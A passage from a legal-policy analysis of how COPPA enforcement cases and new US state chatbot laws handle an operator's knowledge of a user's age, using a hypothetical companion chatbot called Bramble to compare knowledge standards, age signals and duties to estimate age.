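| Staff messages | TikTok | Partly, by discouraging written discussion |
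| Internal reviews and age estimates | Musical.ly, TikTok | Yes, by not making them |

Bramble's operator could avoid three of these types by leaving out the birth-date field and the profile page and never estimating anyone's age. These are ordinary product decisions that would not require lying to an investigator, and the operator would lose little except the ability to sell advertising by age.

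Parents' complaints are harder for an operator to avoid because they come from outside the company. An operator could hide its contact address, but parents can also write to the app store, a journalist or the attorney general. A complaint usually identifies the account and the child's age, so it is good evidence about that user. But parents can't complain about an app they don't know their child is using, and a lonely 11-year-old may have good reason not to tell them.

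Telling staff never to write about children's ages is risky because the instruction itself would suggest that the company knew it had a problem, and staff could still testify. A company can instead reduce such messages by giving staff little to discuss. TikTok's employees wrote about underage accounts because the company had systems for finding them.

Age estimates pose another problem because they may show that a service has many child users without identifying any of them. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 Bramble accounts a 70% chance of belonging to a child under 13. If the estimates are accurate, the operator knows that about 700 of the accounts belong to children, but it can't be certain about any one of them. Because COPPA's main duty is to get consent from a particular child's parent, the operator could argue that it lacks knowledge of any particular child. The government could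 reply that an operator this sure about the group knows it is collecting children's data. The TikTok complaint did not settle the question, since it combined age estimates with evidence about individual accounts and alleged that the service was directed to children.

These cases are better evidence of what the government is willing to argue than of what a court would accept. The first four ended in settlements, and TikTok agreed to settle before any finding of liability. The FTC noted in Xanga's case that such a settlement is not necessarily an admission. The larger actions against companies such as YouTube, Epic Games and Disney relied heavily on COPPA's other trigger, which covers services directed to children.

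The record also leaves out companies that successfully avoided actual knowledge that their users were children. The FTC would have found little evidence against a service that never asked for ages, offered no profiles and received few complaints, and it would have had no case to bring if the strategy was lawful. The number of cases therefore cannot show how common this strategy is. Surveys asking children which services they use would be a better guide, especially if researchers compared the answers with what each service asks at sign-up.

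### When a child tells a chatbot her age

A chatbot company has a harder time than a video app company avoiding knowledge that a user is a child. A 10-year-old whom Bramble never asked for a birth date may write on her first evening that her fourth-grade teacher shouted at her. Unlike a video app, Bramble has to collect what she writes, because its model can't reply without it.

Older guidance comes close to addressing this. In the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, staff attorneys took the view that a website may gain actual knowledge by asking indirect questions, such as "What grade are you in?" A companion chatbot might ask the same question as small talk. If Bramble does so and the child answers "fourth", the operator's software has asked the question and its servers hold the answer. This would be hard to distinguish from a website form, except that nobody at the company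 chose the question in advance.

An operator has a better defence if a child mentions her school year unprompted than if the operator had asked for it. Even so, the phrase "otherwise collecting" in FTC staff guidance seems wide enough to cover her message, and the government used volunteered profile text against both Musical.ly and TikTok. But neither the guidance nor the complaints concerned chatbots, and staff guidance doesn't bind a court.

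The Yelp case supports the view that unread text can count as actual knowledge, since the government treated birth dates in Yelp's database as knowledge without identifying anyone who had read them. A chatbot operator would answer that a birth-date field exists to record a user's age, while a conversation may contain anything. If every chat message counted as knowledge, the operator would have to search all of them for signs that a user is a child, and the FTC has told general-audience services that they don't have to investigate users' ages.

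Chat text is also less reliable evidence of age than a form. Suppose that 6,000 of Bramble's 600,000 monthly users are under 13, and that a quarter of them, or 1,500, write something like "I'm nine" during a month. If 1% of the other 594,000 users write the same words in a story, a joke or a childhood memory, that adds 5,940 people. A simple phrase search would flag 7,440 users, only about 20% of them under 13. A language model that read the surrounding conversation would do much better, and the bot could also ask users their age, but an operator that wanted to avoid knowing would do neither.

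Memory weakens the operator's position. If Bramble's memory feature stores the note "aged 10, in fourth grade, likes horses", the system has picked out the child's age and kept it. That note resembles Yelp's birth-date field much more than a sentence in a long transcript does. The same is true if the bot adjusts its replies to that age, for example by using easier words or offering help with fourth-grade fractions. An investigator can test for this from outside by telling the bot that she is nine and watching what it does over the next few days.

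Bramble's operator could respond by adding a few lines of hidden instructions telling the model never to ask about age or school and to leave both out of its notes. This would be a formal redesign, because the child would have the same conversations while the operator held less evidence of her age. If an investigator found the instructions in internal documents, the operator would say that it had collected less data about children, as a privacy law should encourage. An enforcer would then have to show that the operator's real purpose was to avoid learning who the children were.

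Safety work, however, can give a company actual knowledge that a user is a child. Several chatbot laws require operators to detect suicidal statements, and a careful company might assign trained staff to read the conversations its software flags. Those staff will sometimes read that a user is 11. The company then has a specific employee who knows the user's age, which is stronger proof of actual knowledge than the government described in Yelp's case. An operator worried about COPPA could instead rely entirely on software that returns a hotline number and records nothing else. The operator would know less about its users' ages, but nobody would notice when the software misread messages from a child in danger.

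Legislators can weaken this incentive by requiring less of an operator that learns a user's age. Under COPPA, an operator that learns a user is 11 must get a parent's consent or lose the user. Under a law like Colorado's, an operator that learns a user is 15 must turn on certain protections but can continue the conversation. The operator still has some reason to avoid learning the user's age, particularly if the protections make the bot less absorbing.

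## What COPPA enforcement shows about services directed to children

COPPA also applies to any service directed to children, even if the operator doesn't know any user's age, so an operator can't avoid this test by not asking for birth dates at sign-up. An investigator can check many of the facts relevant to whether a service is directed to children by opening the app. But the operator controls many of those facts, including the artwork, the advertising and the labels it puts on its own content.

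### What makes a service directed to children

Under the federal rule, the FTC weighs several factors together, with no formula, to decide whether a service or a portion of it is directed to children. eCFR's *§ 312.2 Definitions*, the government's online edition of the regulation, lists the service's subject matter, visual content, music and language, along with animated characters, child-oriented activities and rewards, the age of any models, and celebrities who appeal to children. The FTC also considers advertising for the service or on it, and evidence about who uses the service and whom the operator meant to attract.

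The 2025 amendments added four examples of evidence about the audience: marketing plans, statements to consumers or third parties, reviews, and the age of users on similar services. Most commenters who addressed the first two supported including them, but many objected to the reviews and the age of users on similar services. They argued that an operator can't control its reviews, that competitors might post false ones, and that no company has data on its rivals' users. The FTC replied that such evidence may deserve little weight and that operators don't have to monitor it continuously.

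The FTC also considered exempting any operator whose own analysis showed that under-13s made up no more than a set percentage of its audience. One supporter argued that companies would then study their audiences without fear of creating evidence against themselves. Most commenters opposed the idea, some because companies could manipulate the data. The agency dropped it, partly because a single percentage fits badly with a multi-factor test. So Bramble's operator has little legal reason to survey its users, because the results could hurt it and would not guarantee an exemption even if they showed few under-13s.

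### Services with a mixed audience

Some services are directed to children even though children are not their primary audience. The 2025 amendments gave these "mixed audience" services their own definition, though the FTC said this did not change which services the rule covers.

| Type of service | Whom the operator must treat as a child |
|---|---|
| General audience | Users it actually knows are under 13 |
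| Mixed audience, with an age screen | Visitors who identify themselves as under 13, or whom another method identifies |
| Primarily for children | Every visitor |

To qualify for the middle row, an operator must determine a visitor's age before collecting personal information, except for a few limited purposes. The method must be neutral, so a form can't default to an adult birth date or encourage a child to lie. Bramble would have to determine a visitor's age before letting her talk about herself.

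In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 children under 13 who tried to join Bramble would give their real birth dates. If Bramble is primarily for children, its operator needs parental consent for all 1,000. If it has a mixed audience and a neutral age screen, its operator needs consent for only those 300, because the rule treats the service as directed to children only for visitors identified as under 13. Some commenters wanted a further check on self-declared ages. The FTC declined, saying it lacked the evidence to weigh the benefits against the burdens.

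An operator whose app plainly appeals to children therefore gains a lot by arguing that they are not its main audience. Bramble might add a "work stress" mode and advertise it to office workers. If children kept having the same conversations, this would be a formal redesign, though evidence about the actual audience could defeat the operator's argument.

### YouTube's sales pitch

In 2019 the FTC and New York's attorney general accused YouTube and its owner, Google, of tracking viewers of children's channels without parental consent. YouTube used cookies, small files that identify a returning browser, to show those viewers targeted ads, and it shared the revenue with the channels' owners.

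YouTube described itself as a general-audience site, but according to the FTC, Google and YouTube told Mattel, the maker of Barbie, that YouTube was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11 against top TV channels". They told Hasbro, which makes My Little Pony, that it was the "#1 website regularly visited by kids". FTC staff recounted that when an advertiser raised COPPA, a Google employee answered that "we don't have users that are below 13 on YouTube".

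The pitches are strong evidence about YouTube's audience because the company made them voluntarily to customers who cared whether they were true. But COPPA treats a platform differently from the channels it hosts, so the pitches did not settle the legal question. The owner of a child-directed channel is strictly liable when someone else collects children's data through it, while the platform is liable only if it actually knows that the channel is child-directed. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and New York Attorney General Reach $170 Million Settlement*, officials acknowledged that in court they would have to prove this knowledge for each channel.

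The company's boast was about YouTube as a whole, so it does not show what the company knew about one nursery-rhyme channel. The government had better evidence of that. Several owners had told YouTube that their channels were for children, YouTube's rating system had identified other content as child-directed, and YouTube had manually reviewed videos to feature in its YouTube Kids app.

Google and YouTube agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York, a total of $170 million. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the court order in the FTC's *Google YouTube Investigation Materials*. The FTC approved the settlement 3-2. Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who dissented, pointed out that the terms were not significant enough for Google to warn its investors, and feared that the agency was harsher on small firms than on large ones (KQED's *Google, YouTube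 To Pay $170 Million Penalty Over Collecting Kids' Personal Info*).

The order also required YouTube to build a system through which channel owners say whether their content is directed to children. YouTube had to tell channel owners about this obligation and train the staff who deal with them. Collins notes in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy* that some of YouTube's duties went beyond what COPPA requires.

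The resulting label, "made for kids", partly solved the government's problem of proving what YouTube knew, since YouTube can hardly deny knowing that a channel is for children when its owner has labelled it that way. But it also gave the decision to channel owners, who could lose money by answering truthfully. YouTube had earlier warned them that turning off targeted ads "may significantly reduce" their revenue. Fairplay, one of the groups that had asked for the investigation, says in *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* that it urged the FTC not to shift the burden to creators.

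### Disney and the label

From November 2019, YouTube channel owners could set the "made for kids" label for a whole channel or for each video. On videos with that label, YouTube turns off targeted advertising, comments and several other features that rely on user data.

Disney, which has run more than 1,250 YouTube channels since 2020, generally chose whether to label videos as made for kids by channel, and left each new video with its channel's setting. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), clips from *Cars*, a film about talking vehicles, were labelled as made for kids on the Pixar Cars channel. Very similar clips on the main Pixar channel were not, so YouTube could show targeted ads to the children watching them. A child who found a clip through a search might never see the channel's page, so the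 channel's setting was a poor guide to who was watching.

In June 2020 YouTube told Disney that it had changed the labels on more than 300 videos, including clips from *Frozen* and *Toy Story*. According to the government, Disney's privacy staff knew about the changes, but the company kept its policy. The government also alleged that Disney had marked some videos as not made for kids on channels that were made for kids, such as Disney Junior, errors that the policy doesn't explain. At least twelve targeted advertising campaigns ran on those channels, with more than 350,000 ad impressions.

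Disney's motive is unclear. The complaint does not allege that Disney chose the policy to escape COPPA, and one setting per channel is convenient for a company with tens of thousands of videos. Those twelve campaigns can't have earned much, since 350,000 impressions at a hypothetical $10 per thousand would bring in $3,500. However, Disney also received a share of the revenue from YouTube's own advertising on its videos, so wrong labels could make it money whatever the reason for them. Videos on just three dozen channels had about 1.2 billion US views in three months of 2020.

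The problem was now the labels chosen by YouTube's channel owners, rather than YouTube's claim that it had no child users. In December 2025 a judge approved an order requiring Disney to pay $10 million and review whether its videos need the label. Disney does not need the review programme if YouTube adopts technology that can determine the age, or age range, of all its users. The FTC said this exception anticipated the growing use of such technology. Labels would then matter less, but the outcome would depend on how accurate the age checks were.

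### Fortnite and Kurbo

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, settled a larger case in 2022. The government alleged that Fortnite was directed to children and that Epic had collected children's data without telling parents or getting their consent. Epic agreed to a $275 million penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Epic Games Inc., Developer of Fortnite Video Game, Agrees to $275 Million*.

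Fortnite is a shooting game that many adults play, so evidence about its audience mattered. The FTC pointed to surveys of players, messages to Epic's support staff, and the toys and other merchandise Epic had licensed. The law firm ZwillGen concluded that the agency looks beyond the product when it decides whether a service is directed to children. An operator that redesigns its game for older players but still licenses children's toys would therefore give the FTC evidence that the game is directed to children.

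Epic began asking players their age two years after launch. Fenwick's *FTC's Aggressive Enforcement of Children's Privacy and Dark Patterns* explains that the FTC considered the age screen ineffective because it missed players who had already registered or who played without an account. A chatbot company that added an age question only for new accounts would have the same gaps.

The government brought a separate claim over Fortnite's voice and text chat, which Epic turned on by default while matching children and teenagers with strangers. According to the government's allegations, as summarized in Orrick's *6 Top Takeaways from the FTC’s $520 Million Landmark Epic Games Settlements* (2023), players were bullied, threatened and harassed, and Epic kept the default despite warnings from its own staff. This claim relied on the general federal ban on unfair business practices, so it could protect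 teenagers, who are too old for COPPA.

The Fortnite settlement required chat to stay off for children under 13 unless a parent agreed, while teenagers could turn it on themselves (Loeb & Loeb's *Fortnite Video Game Maker Settles FTC Privacy, Deception Claims* (2023)). A similar order for Bramble might turn off evening check-ins for teenagers by default. It would apply directly to the feature that worried parents, which COPPA's data collection rules affect only indirectly.

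A smaller case from the same year concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed for children as young as eight. The sign-up screen said that under-13s had to join through a parent, but a child could register alone by choosing the option for users over 13. The FTC alleged that this design encouraged children to lie. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13 and kept their access to the app. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million.

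### What the YouTube settlement cost

The label also affected honest channel owners. In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied 5,066 top American YouTube channels before and after January 2020, when YouTube restricted personalisation on children's content. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in children's channels with the change in other channels. For example, if both groups averaged 10 videos a month in 2019, and children's channels then fell to 9 while the others rose to 10.3, the estimated effect would be a loss of 1.3 videos a month, or 13%.

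The study's main estimates for children's channels, as Johnson and colleagues summarise them, were:

| Measure | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Content produced | −13% |
| Share of original content | −11% |
| Manual captioning | −27% |
| User ratings | −10% |
| Views | −20% |

Creators also shifted towards content not directed to children, and both production and viewing became more concentrated among the top children's channels. Small channels may have suffered most because they depend more on recommendations to find viewers.

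The comparison is much better than counting videos before and after the change, because it accounts for trends that affected all of YouTube. It could still exaggerate the effect if viewers moved from children's channels to the comparison channels, because the same views would count as a loss for one group and a gain for the other. The pandemic also began about two months after the change and kept children at home. If that raised viewing of children's channels more than viewing of others, the true loss was larger than the estimate.

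The results also combine the effects of several restrictions. According to the published version of *COPPAcalypse?*, YouTube limited subscriber notifications and playlists as well as personalised ads. A rule that restricted only the ads might therefore have done less harm. The estimates also do not put a value on the privacy that children gained. A parent might accept fewer new videos in return for less tracking, but would probably be less happy if the remaining videos were also worse.

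A chatbot company would face a similar choice if a law put heavy duties on products for children. It could build a good product for ten-year-olds and pay for compliance, or design for adults and hope that ten-year-olds stayed away. If they did stay away, designing for adults would be a substantive redesign, but children would have fewer products made for them. If they used the adult version anyway, they might be worse off than before.

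### Services "likely to be accessed by children"

The United Kingdom and California have tried a broader test. The UK's children's code, which its data protection regulator has applied since September 2021, covers online services likely to be accessed by people under 18, whether or not the provider aims at them. Under the code, "likely" means more probable than not. California borrowed the phrase "likely to be accessed" for its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022. The act covers businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or the amount of personal data they handle.

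California's definition lists six indicators that children are likely to use a service:

1. It is directed to children under COPPA.
2. Reliable evidence about its audience shows that a significant number of children routinely use it.
3. It carries advertisements marketed to children.
4. It is substantially similar to a service that meets the second indicator.
5. It has design elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons or music.
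6. The company's own research shows that children are a significant part of the audience.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit read any one of these indicators as enough. It reasoned that otherwise a company with substantial internal evidence of child users could escape coverage by contesting outside data. On this reading, an operator gains little by refusing to study its audience, because an outside survey could still establish the second indicator even without the internal evidence needed for the sixth.

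The act's rule on ages also reverses COPPA's incentive. A covered business must either estimate the ages of child users, with a certainty suited to the risks of its data practices, or give all users the privacy protections meant for children. An operator that doesn't want to know which users are children can choose the second option without making adults identify themselves, but not knowing doesn't excuse it from protecting children.

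NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued before the act took effect, and the case has gone through two rounds:

- A district court blocked the whole act in 2023.
- In 2024 the Ninth Circuit left in place the block on a requirement to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material, but told the district court to reconsider most of the rest.
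- The district court blocked the whole act again. This time it held that the coverage definition made the law depend on the content of speech, which usually means that a law must pass the strictest constitutional test.
- In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on the act as a whole and on the age-estimation rule. It kept the block on limits on the use of children's data and on manipulative design, which it considered too vague.

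The Ninth Circuit's 2026 decision left open whether the definition is constitutional. NetChoice had challenged the law in all its applications, so it had to show what kinds of business the law covers and how many of those applications violate free speech, and the court found that it had not. California had pointed to services such as Lyft and Venmo, which children might use for reasons unrelated to anything the companies publish. A particular company could still argue that the act is unconstitutional as applied to it. Several of the most consequential provisions remain blocked, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026).

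The court's reasoning also bears on how to draft a chatbot law. Traffic data can show whether a significant number of children use a service, but deciding whether it has cartoons that appeal to them may require someone to examine its content, which raises more difficult free-speech questions. The court did not decide whether any of the indicators targets expression. It noted that a federal court in Ohio had refused in 2024 to treat a definition based on users' ages as content based. A year later, the Ohio court found that the same law's exceptions for product review sites and established media outlets were content based. An exemption can therefore weaken a law in court as well as let providers avoid it.

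Vague duties are easier to fix than a defective definition. In *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that California could remove the unclear language and keep the substance. It adds that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina don't use the terms the court rejected.

### Bramble and general assistants

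Bramble has 6,000 monthly users under 13, or 1% of its audience, and lets visitors choose a cartoon animal. The low percentage suggests a general-audience app, but the animals are evidence that it is directed to children. The government would have a much stronger case if the operator also advertised in children's games or pitched Bramble to investors as a companion for fourth-graders.

| Product | Directed to children under COPPA | Likely to be accessed by children in California |
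|---|---|---|
| Bramble with cartoon animals | Arguable | Probably yes |
| Bramble without characters | Probably not | Probably yes, because 60,000 users are minors |
| General assistant popular with teenagers | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Coding assistant sold to companies | No | Probably not |

Replacing the animals with a plain text box might keep Bramble from triggering COPPA. The redesign would help less in California, where having 60,000 minors might be enough to bring Bramble under the act, although the listed indicators give no number for "significant". The act allows up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation, or $150 million if it affected all 60,000. That is far above the $500,000 caps in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska.

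COPPA's factors work best for content that is the same for every viewer, such as a video. A general assistant may write a tax letter for one person and a bedtime story for another. Its subject matter depends on the user, so the bedtime story is weak evidence of whom the company meant to attract. If the company adds a homework mode with a cartoon owl, an enforcer could treat that mode as a portion directed to children, even though the rest of the assistant is for everyone.

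Chatbot platforms that let users publish their own characters are more like YouTube. If a user created a talking pony that appealed mainly to seven-year-olds, the government could follow the YouTube case by treating the pony as a child-directed service and trying to prove that the platform knew it was one. The platform might respond by asking creators to label their characters. But if a "made for kids" label would cause the pony to lose its memory or advertising revenue, its creator would have a reason to label it as intended for adults.

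For teenagers, the choice of trigger matters more than any of these details. COPPA does not protect a 15-year-old who confides in a general assistant every night. A "likely to be accessed" trigger would probably cover the assistant without proof that anyone knew her age. It would also cover many other services that teenagers use, such as payment apps and ticket sellers, so it works best with duties that those companies can reasonably meet. California's duties mainly concern data and design, and they do not require an assistant to refer her to a crisis service. A legislature could attach that duty to the same trigger, and a company would then owe it to her without first having to find out her age.

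## Legal substitutes for actual knowledge of age

Most companion chatbot laws depend on the individual user's age, unlike a "likely to be accessed" test, but many accept a substitute for actual knowledge of that age. The table starts with the standard that gives operators the most to gain from not learning a user's age.

| Standard | Operative words | Where it appears | What ignorance still gains |
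|---|---|---|---|
| Wilful disregard | "willfully disregards the consumer's age" | California's consumer privacy law | Most of the benefit, unless the operator had strong suspicions |
| Reason to know | "knows, or has reason to know" | Most companion laws | No duties toward minors who reveal nothing |
| Implied knowledge | "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" | CHATBOT Act, a federal bill | Much the same, though more kinds of evidence count |
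| Age signal | "even if the developer willfully disregards the signal" | California's AB 1043 | Nothing, if the signal shows a minor |
| Duty to estimate age | "commercially reasonable methods or generally accepted methods" | Colorado | The benefit of choosing a weak method |
| Protection until shown to be an adult | "unless the operator has actual knowledge the user is not a child" | An option in California's SB 1119; New York's 2026 law works similarly | Nothing |

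### Suspicion, available information and circumstances

California's privacy law limits the sale of personal data about consumers under 16. It treats a business that wilfully disregards a consumer's age as having actual knowledge of it, according to a provision quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1043 (Wicks)*. Courts can make this kind of standard hard to meet. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that a company is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids learning it.

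If a court applied that test to Bramble, the operator would be in trouble if it received a hundred complaints from parents and told staff to stop opening them. It would probably be safe if it just left the birth-date field off its sign-up page, since the omission doesn't show what the operator believed.

Tobey and colleagues found that most companion laws apply when the provider either actually knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor. Having reason to know is a form of constructive knowledge. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a person has "reason to know" a fact if he already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it. He "should know" a fact if reasonable care would have led him to discover it, so only this second standard can require him to look for more information.

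If a girl tells Bramble that she has a ninth-grade history test tomorrow, the operator has reason to know that she is about 14. It has no such reason if she talks only about her dog, even if many other children use the app. Connecticut's law, which refers to an operator with reason to believe that a user is under 18, probably doesn't cover her in the second case. Georgia's law refers to what the operator reasonably should have known, so an enforcer could argue that the operator of a companion app with many teenage users should have asked her age.

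The U.S. Senate's *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, treats a provider as knowing a user's age when that knowledge is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The phrase comes from the Federal Trade Commission Act, where it determines when a company can owe penalties for breaking a rule. An enforcer would look at all the circumstances, including whether a reasonable and prudent person would have known the user's age. Evidence from outside the conversation could count, such as the user having reached Bramble through an advertisement in a children's game.

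But the same section says that a company need not add an age gate, verify ages or collect any age data that it doesn't already collect in the normal course of business. An operator that collects very little data would still have little from which anyone could infer a user's age. It would also have a strong reason not to collect more, because under the bill a company that knows a user is 15 must get a parent's consent before she can open an account, and must close an existing account if no parent has consented.

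Some legislators chose wording much closer to actual knowledge. The March version of Hawaii's bill protected users whom the operator knew with "reasonable certainty" to be minors, and Arizona's vetoed bill was similar. An operator could argue that even an estimated 70% chance that a user is a minor falls short of reasonable certainty. The standard still helps an enforcer when the evidence is strong but no one at the company has concluded that the user is a minor.

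California considered moving in the same direction. SB 243 imposed some duties when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) analysed a bill to replace "knows" with "actual knowledge" and described the bill as expanding SB 243's protections. The bill did strengthen the rule on sexual content, but the new knowledge standard could not have helped enforcers, because "knows" left them some room to argue for constructive knowledge and "actual knowledge" would have removed it. In the passages the committee quoted, the industry coalition that opposed SB 300 objected to the sexual content rule, not to the change in the knowledge standard.

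### The age signal in AB 1043

All of these standards leave the operator some control over what it learns. California's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, reduces that control by having the device supply the user's age range. The legislature amended it in September 2026 through AB 1856, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the statutory text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), a page from a service that tracks legislation, it works as follows:

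1. When someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of the device's main user. An adult user answers for herself, and a parent answers for a child. The law does not require proof.
2. The operating system turns the answer into an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads an app and opens it, the developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
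4. The operating system or store sends the bracket, which is the age signal. It may send only the minimum information needed to comply.
5. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, "even if the developer willfully disregards the signal".

If the signal puts one of Bramble's users in the 13-to-15 bracket, the operator cannot avoid legal knowledge of that by deleting the signal or hiding it from staff, because the law deems it to know the user's age bracket once it receives the signal. Refusing to request the signal would be a separate violation. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

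Knowing a user's age has no effect unless another rule specifies what to do about it. The law firm Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* notes that AB 1043 does not specify how a developer must respond to an age signal, whereas laws in Utah and Texas require parental consent. The signal could also matter under COPPA. A state can't redefine actual knowledge in a federal statute, but an operator that receives an "under 13" signal has information that the user is a child. The government treated Yelp's stored birth dates as knowledge, and a stored signal looks much the same.

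A wrong signal can protect the operator. If a 14-year-old uses an old phone her father set up for himself, Bramble receives an adult signal and must normally treat it as the primary indicator of her age. If the operator has "internal clear and convincing information" that her age is different, it must use that information instead. A note in Bramble's memory that she is 14 and in ninth grade might meet this test, while one ambiguous joke about homework probably would not. So the operator still has some reason not to collect evidence that could contradict an adult signal. The law also creates no liability when someone other than the device's main user borrows it.

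The signal covers some children whom account-based laws miss, because the developer must request it whether or not the child registers with the app. It is less useful on the web. A developer's knowledge extends to its website when the user creates an account or logs in there, but the wording does not clearly cover logged-out chat. If a chatbot has no app, its developer has no signal to request. Versions of AB 1856 reproduced by CalMatters would have extended the system to browsers and website operators. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded concerns from the trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet about including more online spaces, and the final law left out browser providers.

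Suppose all 60,000 of Bramble's minor users live in California. If 48,000 use the app and 36,000 of those have devices set to the correct age bracket, the operator is deemed to know that those 36,000 are minors, whether or not anyone checks. It may treat the other 12,000 app users as adults unless it has clear evidence that they are minors. It receives no age signal for the 12,000 who only chat on its website without logging in. Bramble could enlarge that group by closing its app and sending everyone to the website, but it would lose its place in the app stores.

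Many users will not have an age signal on the first day. Operating system providers have until July 1, 2027 to offer a way to enter the user's age on devices set up before 2027. Developers have until the same date to request signals for most apps that people had already downloaded.

### SB 1119 and the choice to protect everyone

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, attaches substantial duties to the signal. In *A Victory for Children*, a release from the California State Senate, the authors of the bill describe it as "mandatory age assurance" using the signal. The final text of SB 1119 is more flexible, because an operator must do one of two things:

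- **Determine the user's age.** The operator uses the AB 1043 signal. If it can't determine her age that way, it must rely on an age determination under California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds.
- **Protect every user.** The operator applies the law's safeguards and data limits for children to everyone. Memory, notifications and time limits must stay at their child settings unless it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child.

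The fallback reduces what Bramble would gain by closing its app, although the drafting is awkward. Under the social media law, from 2027 a company must have "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor before showing her an addictive feed. Bramble has no such feed, so it may not have made that determination. A court would probably read the fallback as requiring Bramble to make a reasonable determination of its own.

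If everyone is protected by default, an operator can relax the default settings only after learning that a user is an adult. This reverses the usual effect of actual knowledge, since under COPPA an operator acquires duties by learning that a user is a child. Memory and push notifications would be off for Bramble's 540,000 adult users, who would also face the time limits meant for children, until the operator knew their ages.

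The exception for known adults covers only those settings. Under a literal reading, an operator that chose this option would also have to take measures against romantic talk and excessive flattery with every user, including adults who had proved their age with a passport. The option therefore suits a homework helper much better than a companion app.

Applying the safeguards to every user may also appeal to companies as an unintended way to avoid risk assessments and audits. Except in a few sections, SB 1119 defines an operator as one who allows child users "once age has been determined". A company that protects everyone never determines anyone's age, so it could argue that it owes the safeguards but not the assessments or audits. A court might reject this argument as contrary to the law's purpose, but the legislature could remove the doubt with one sentence.

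An operator can avoid most of SB 1119 by banning minors. It must then check ages and publish a short description of how it does so, but it does not have to provide any of the safeguards. If Bramble banned minors, a 15-year-old whose age signal was correct would lose access, which is a substantive redesign for her. A 15-year-old whose signal wrongly identified her as an adult would get the adult version without any of the law's protections for children.

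The law's provisions start on different dates:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The choice between determining age and protecting everyone |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, safeguards for children and limits on using their data |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots |
| January 1, 2032 | End of the audit exemption for operators with under $500 million in revenue |

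The age rule has no start date, so it should take effect on California's usual date, January 1. The same applies to the part of SB 1119 that deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, such as break reminders, but the duties that replace them begin on July 1. For the six months in between, California's companion laws seem to give a known 15-year-old less protection than they do now, although SB 243's crisis protocol for all users remains in force.

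From July, SB 1119 allows penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If Bramble negligently failed to protect the 36,000 minors the signal identified, the maximum would be $180 million. That is probably enough to make ignoring the law too risky, even if enforcement is rare.

### Duties to estimate age in Colorado and Georgia

The Colorado General Assembly requires operators to estimate every user's age by "commercially reasonable methods or generally accepted methods". From January 1, 2027, an operator that did not estimate users' ages would be in breach, even if no one could prove it knew that any user was a child.

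The operator can still choose a method that identifies few children. Because the two phrases are joined by "or", Bramble could argue that a birth-date question is generally accepted if most companion apps use one. An enforcer would answer that a method everyone knows is easy to fool does not produce an estimate. The Colorado attorney general released proposed rules on August 11, according to Tobey and colleagues, and the final rules could settle this question. The Colorado General Assembly's July fiscal note lists no new spending or positions for the act, so the state has not planned for extra staff to check compliance.

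An uncertain age estimate may not trigger the duties toward minors, because they apply only if the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. The Colorado General Assembly's April version of the bill also counted "reasonable certainty" reached through estimation, but the official summary of the final act mentions only knowledge. If Bramble's software estimated that a user was probably 16, the operator might argue that it had made the required estimate but still did not know she was a minor. To prevent this, Colorado could require operators to treat a user as a minor whenever they estimate that she probably is one.

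Georgia's duty to estimate age is narrower. According to Tobey and colleagues, it applies when estimation is proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. Bramble's operator could block sexual content for everyone and then argue that it need not estimate ages. That would remove one serious harm, but a 14-year-old could still form an intense attachment to the bot. Georgia's other protections cover minors the operator should know about, so a court might still expect it to recognize that she is a minor.

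### New York's two conditions

New York's 2026 law contains both an actual-knowledge standard and a compulsory age check. In the New York State Senate's text, a "covered minor" is a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. But an operator may offer the restricted features, such as memory of personal matters from earlier sessions, only if two conditions hold:

- the user is not a covered minor; and
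- the operator has used a permitted method to determine that she is not one.

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business association, argued that these standards conflict. It addressed an earlier version of the bill, but the relevant structure is the same. On the Council's reading, the definition limits the law to known minors, while the age check makes the operator investigate everyone. The outcomes are easier to see case by case:

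| What has happened | May Bramble offer the restricted features? |
|---|---|
| The operator has not checked the user's age | No |
| A permitted check shows that she is an adult | Yes |
| A check shows that she is an adult, but staff later learn that she is 15 | No |
| She says that she is 15 | No |

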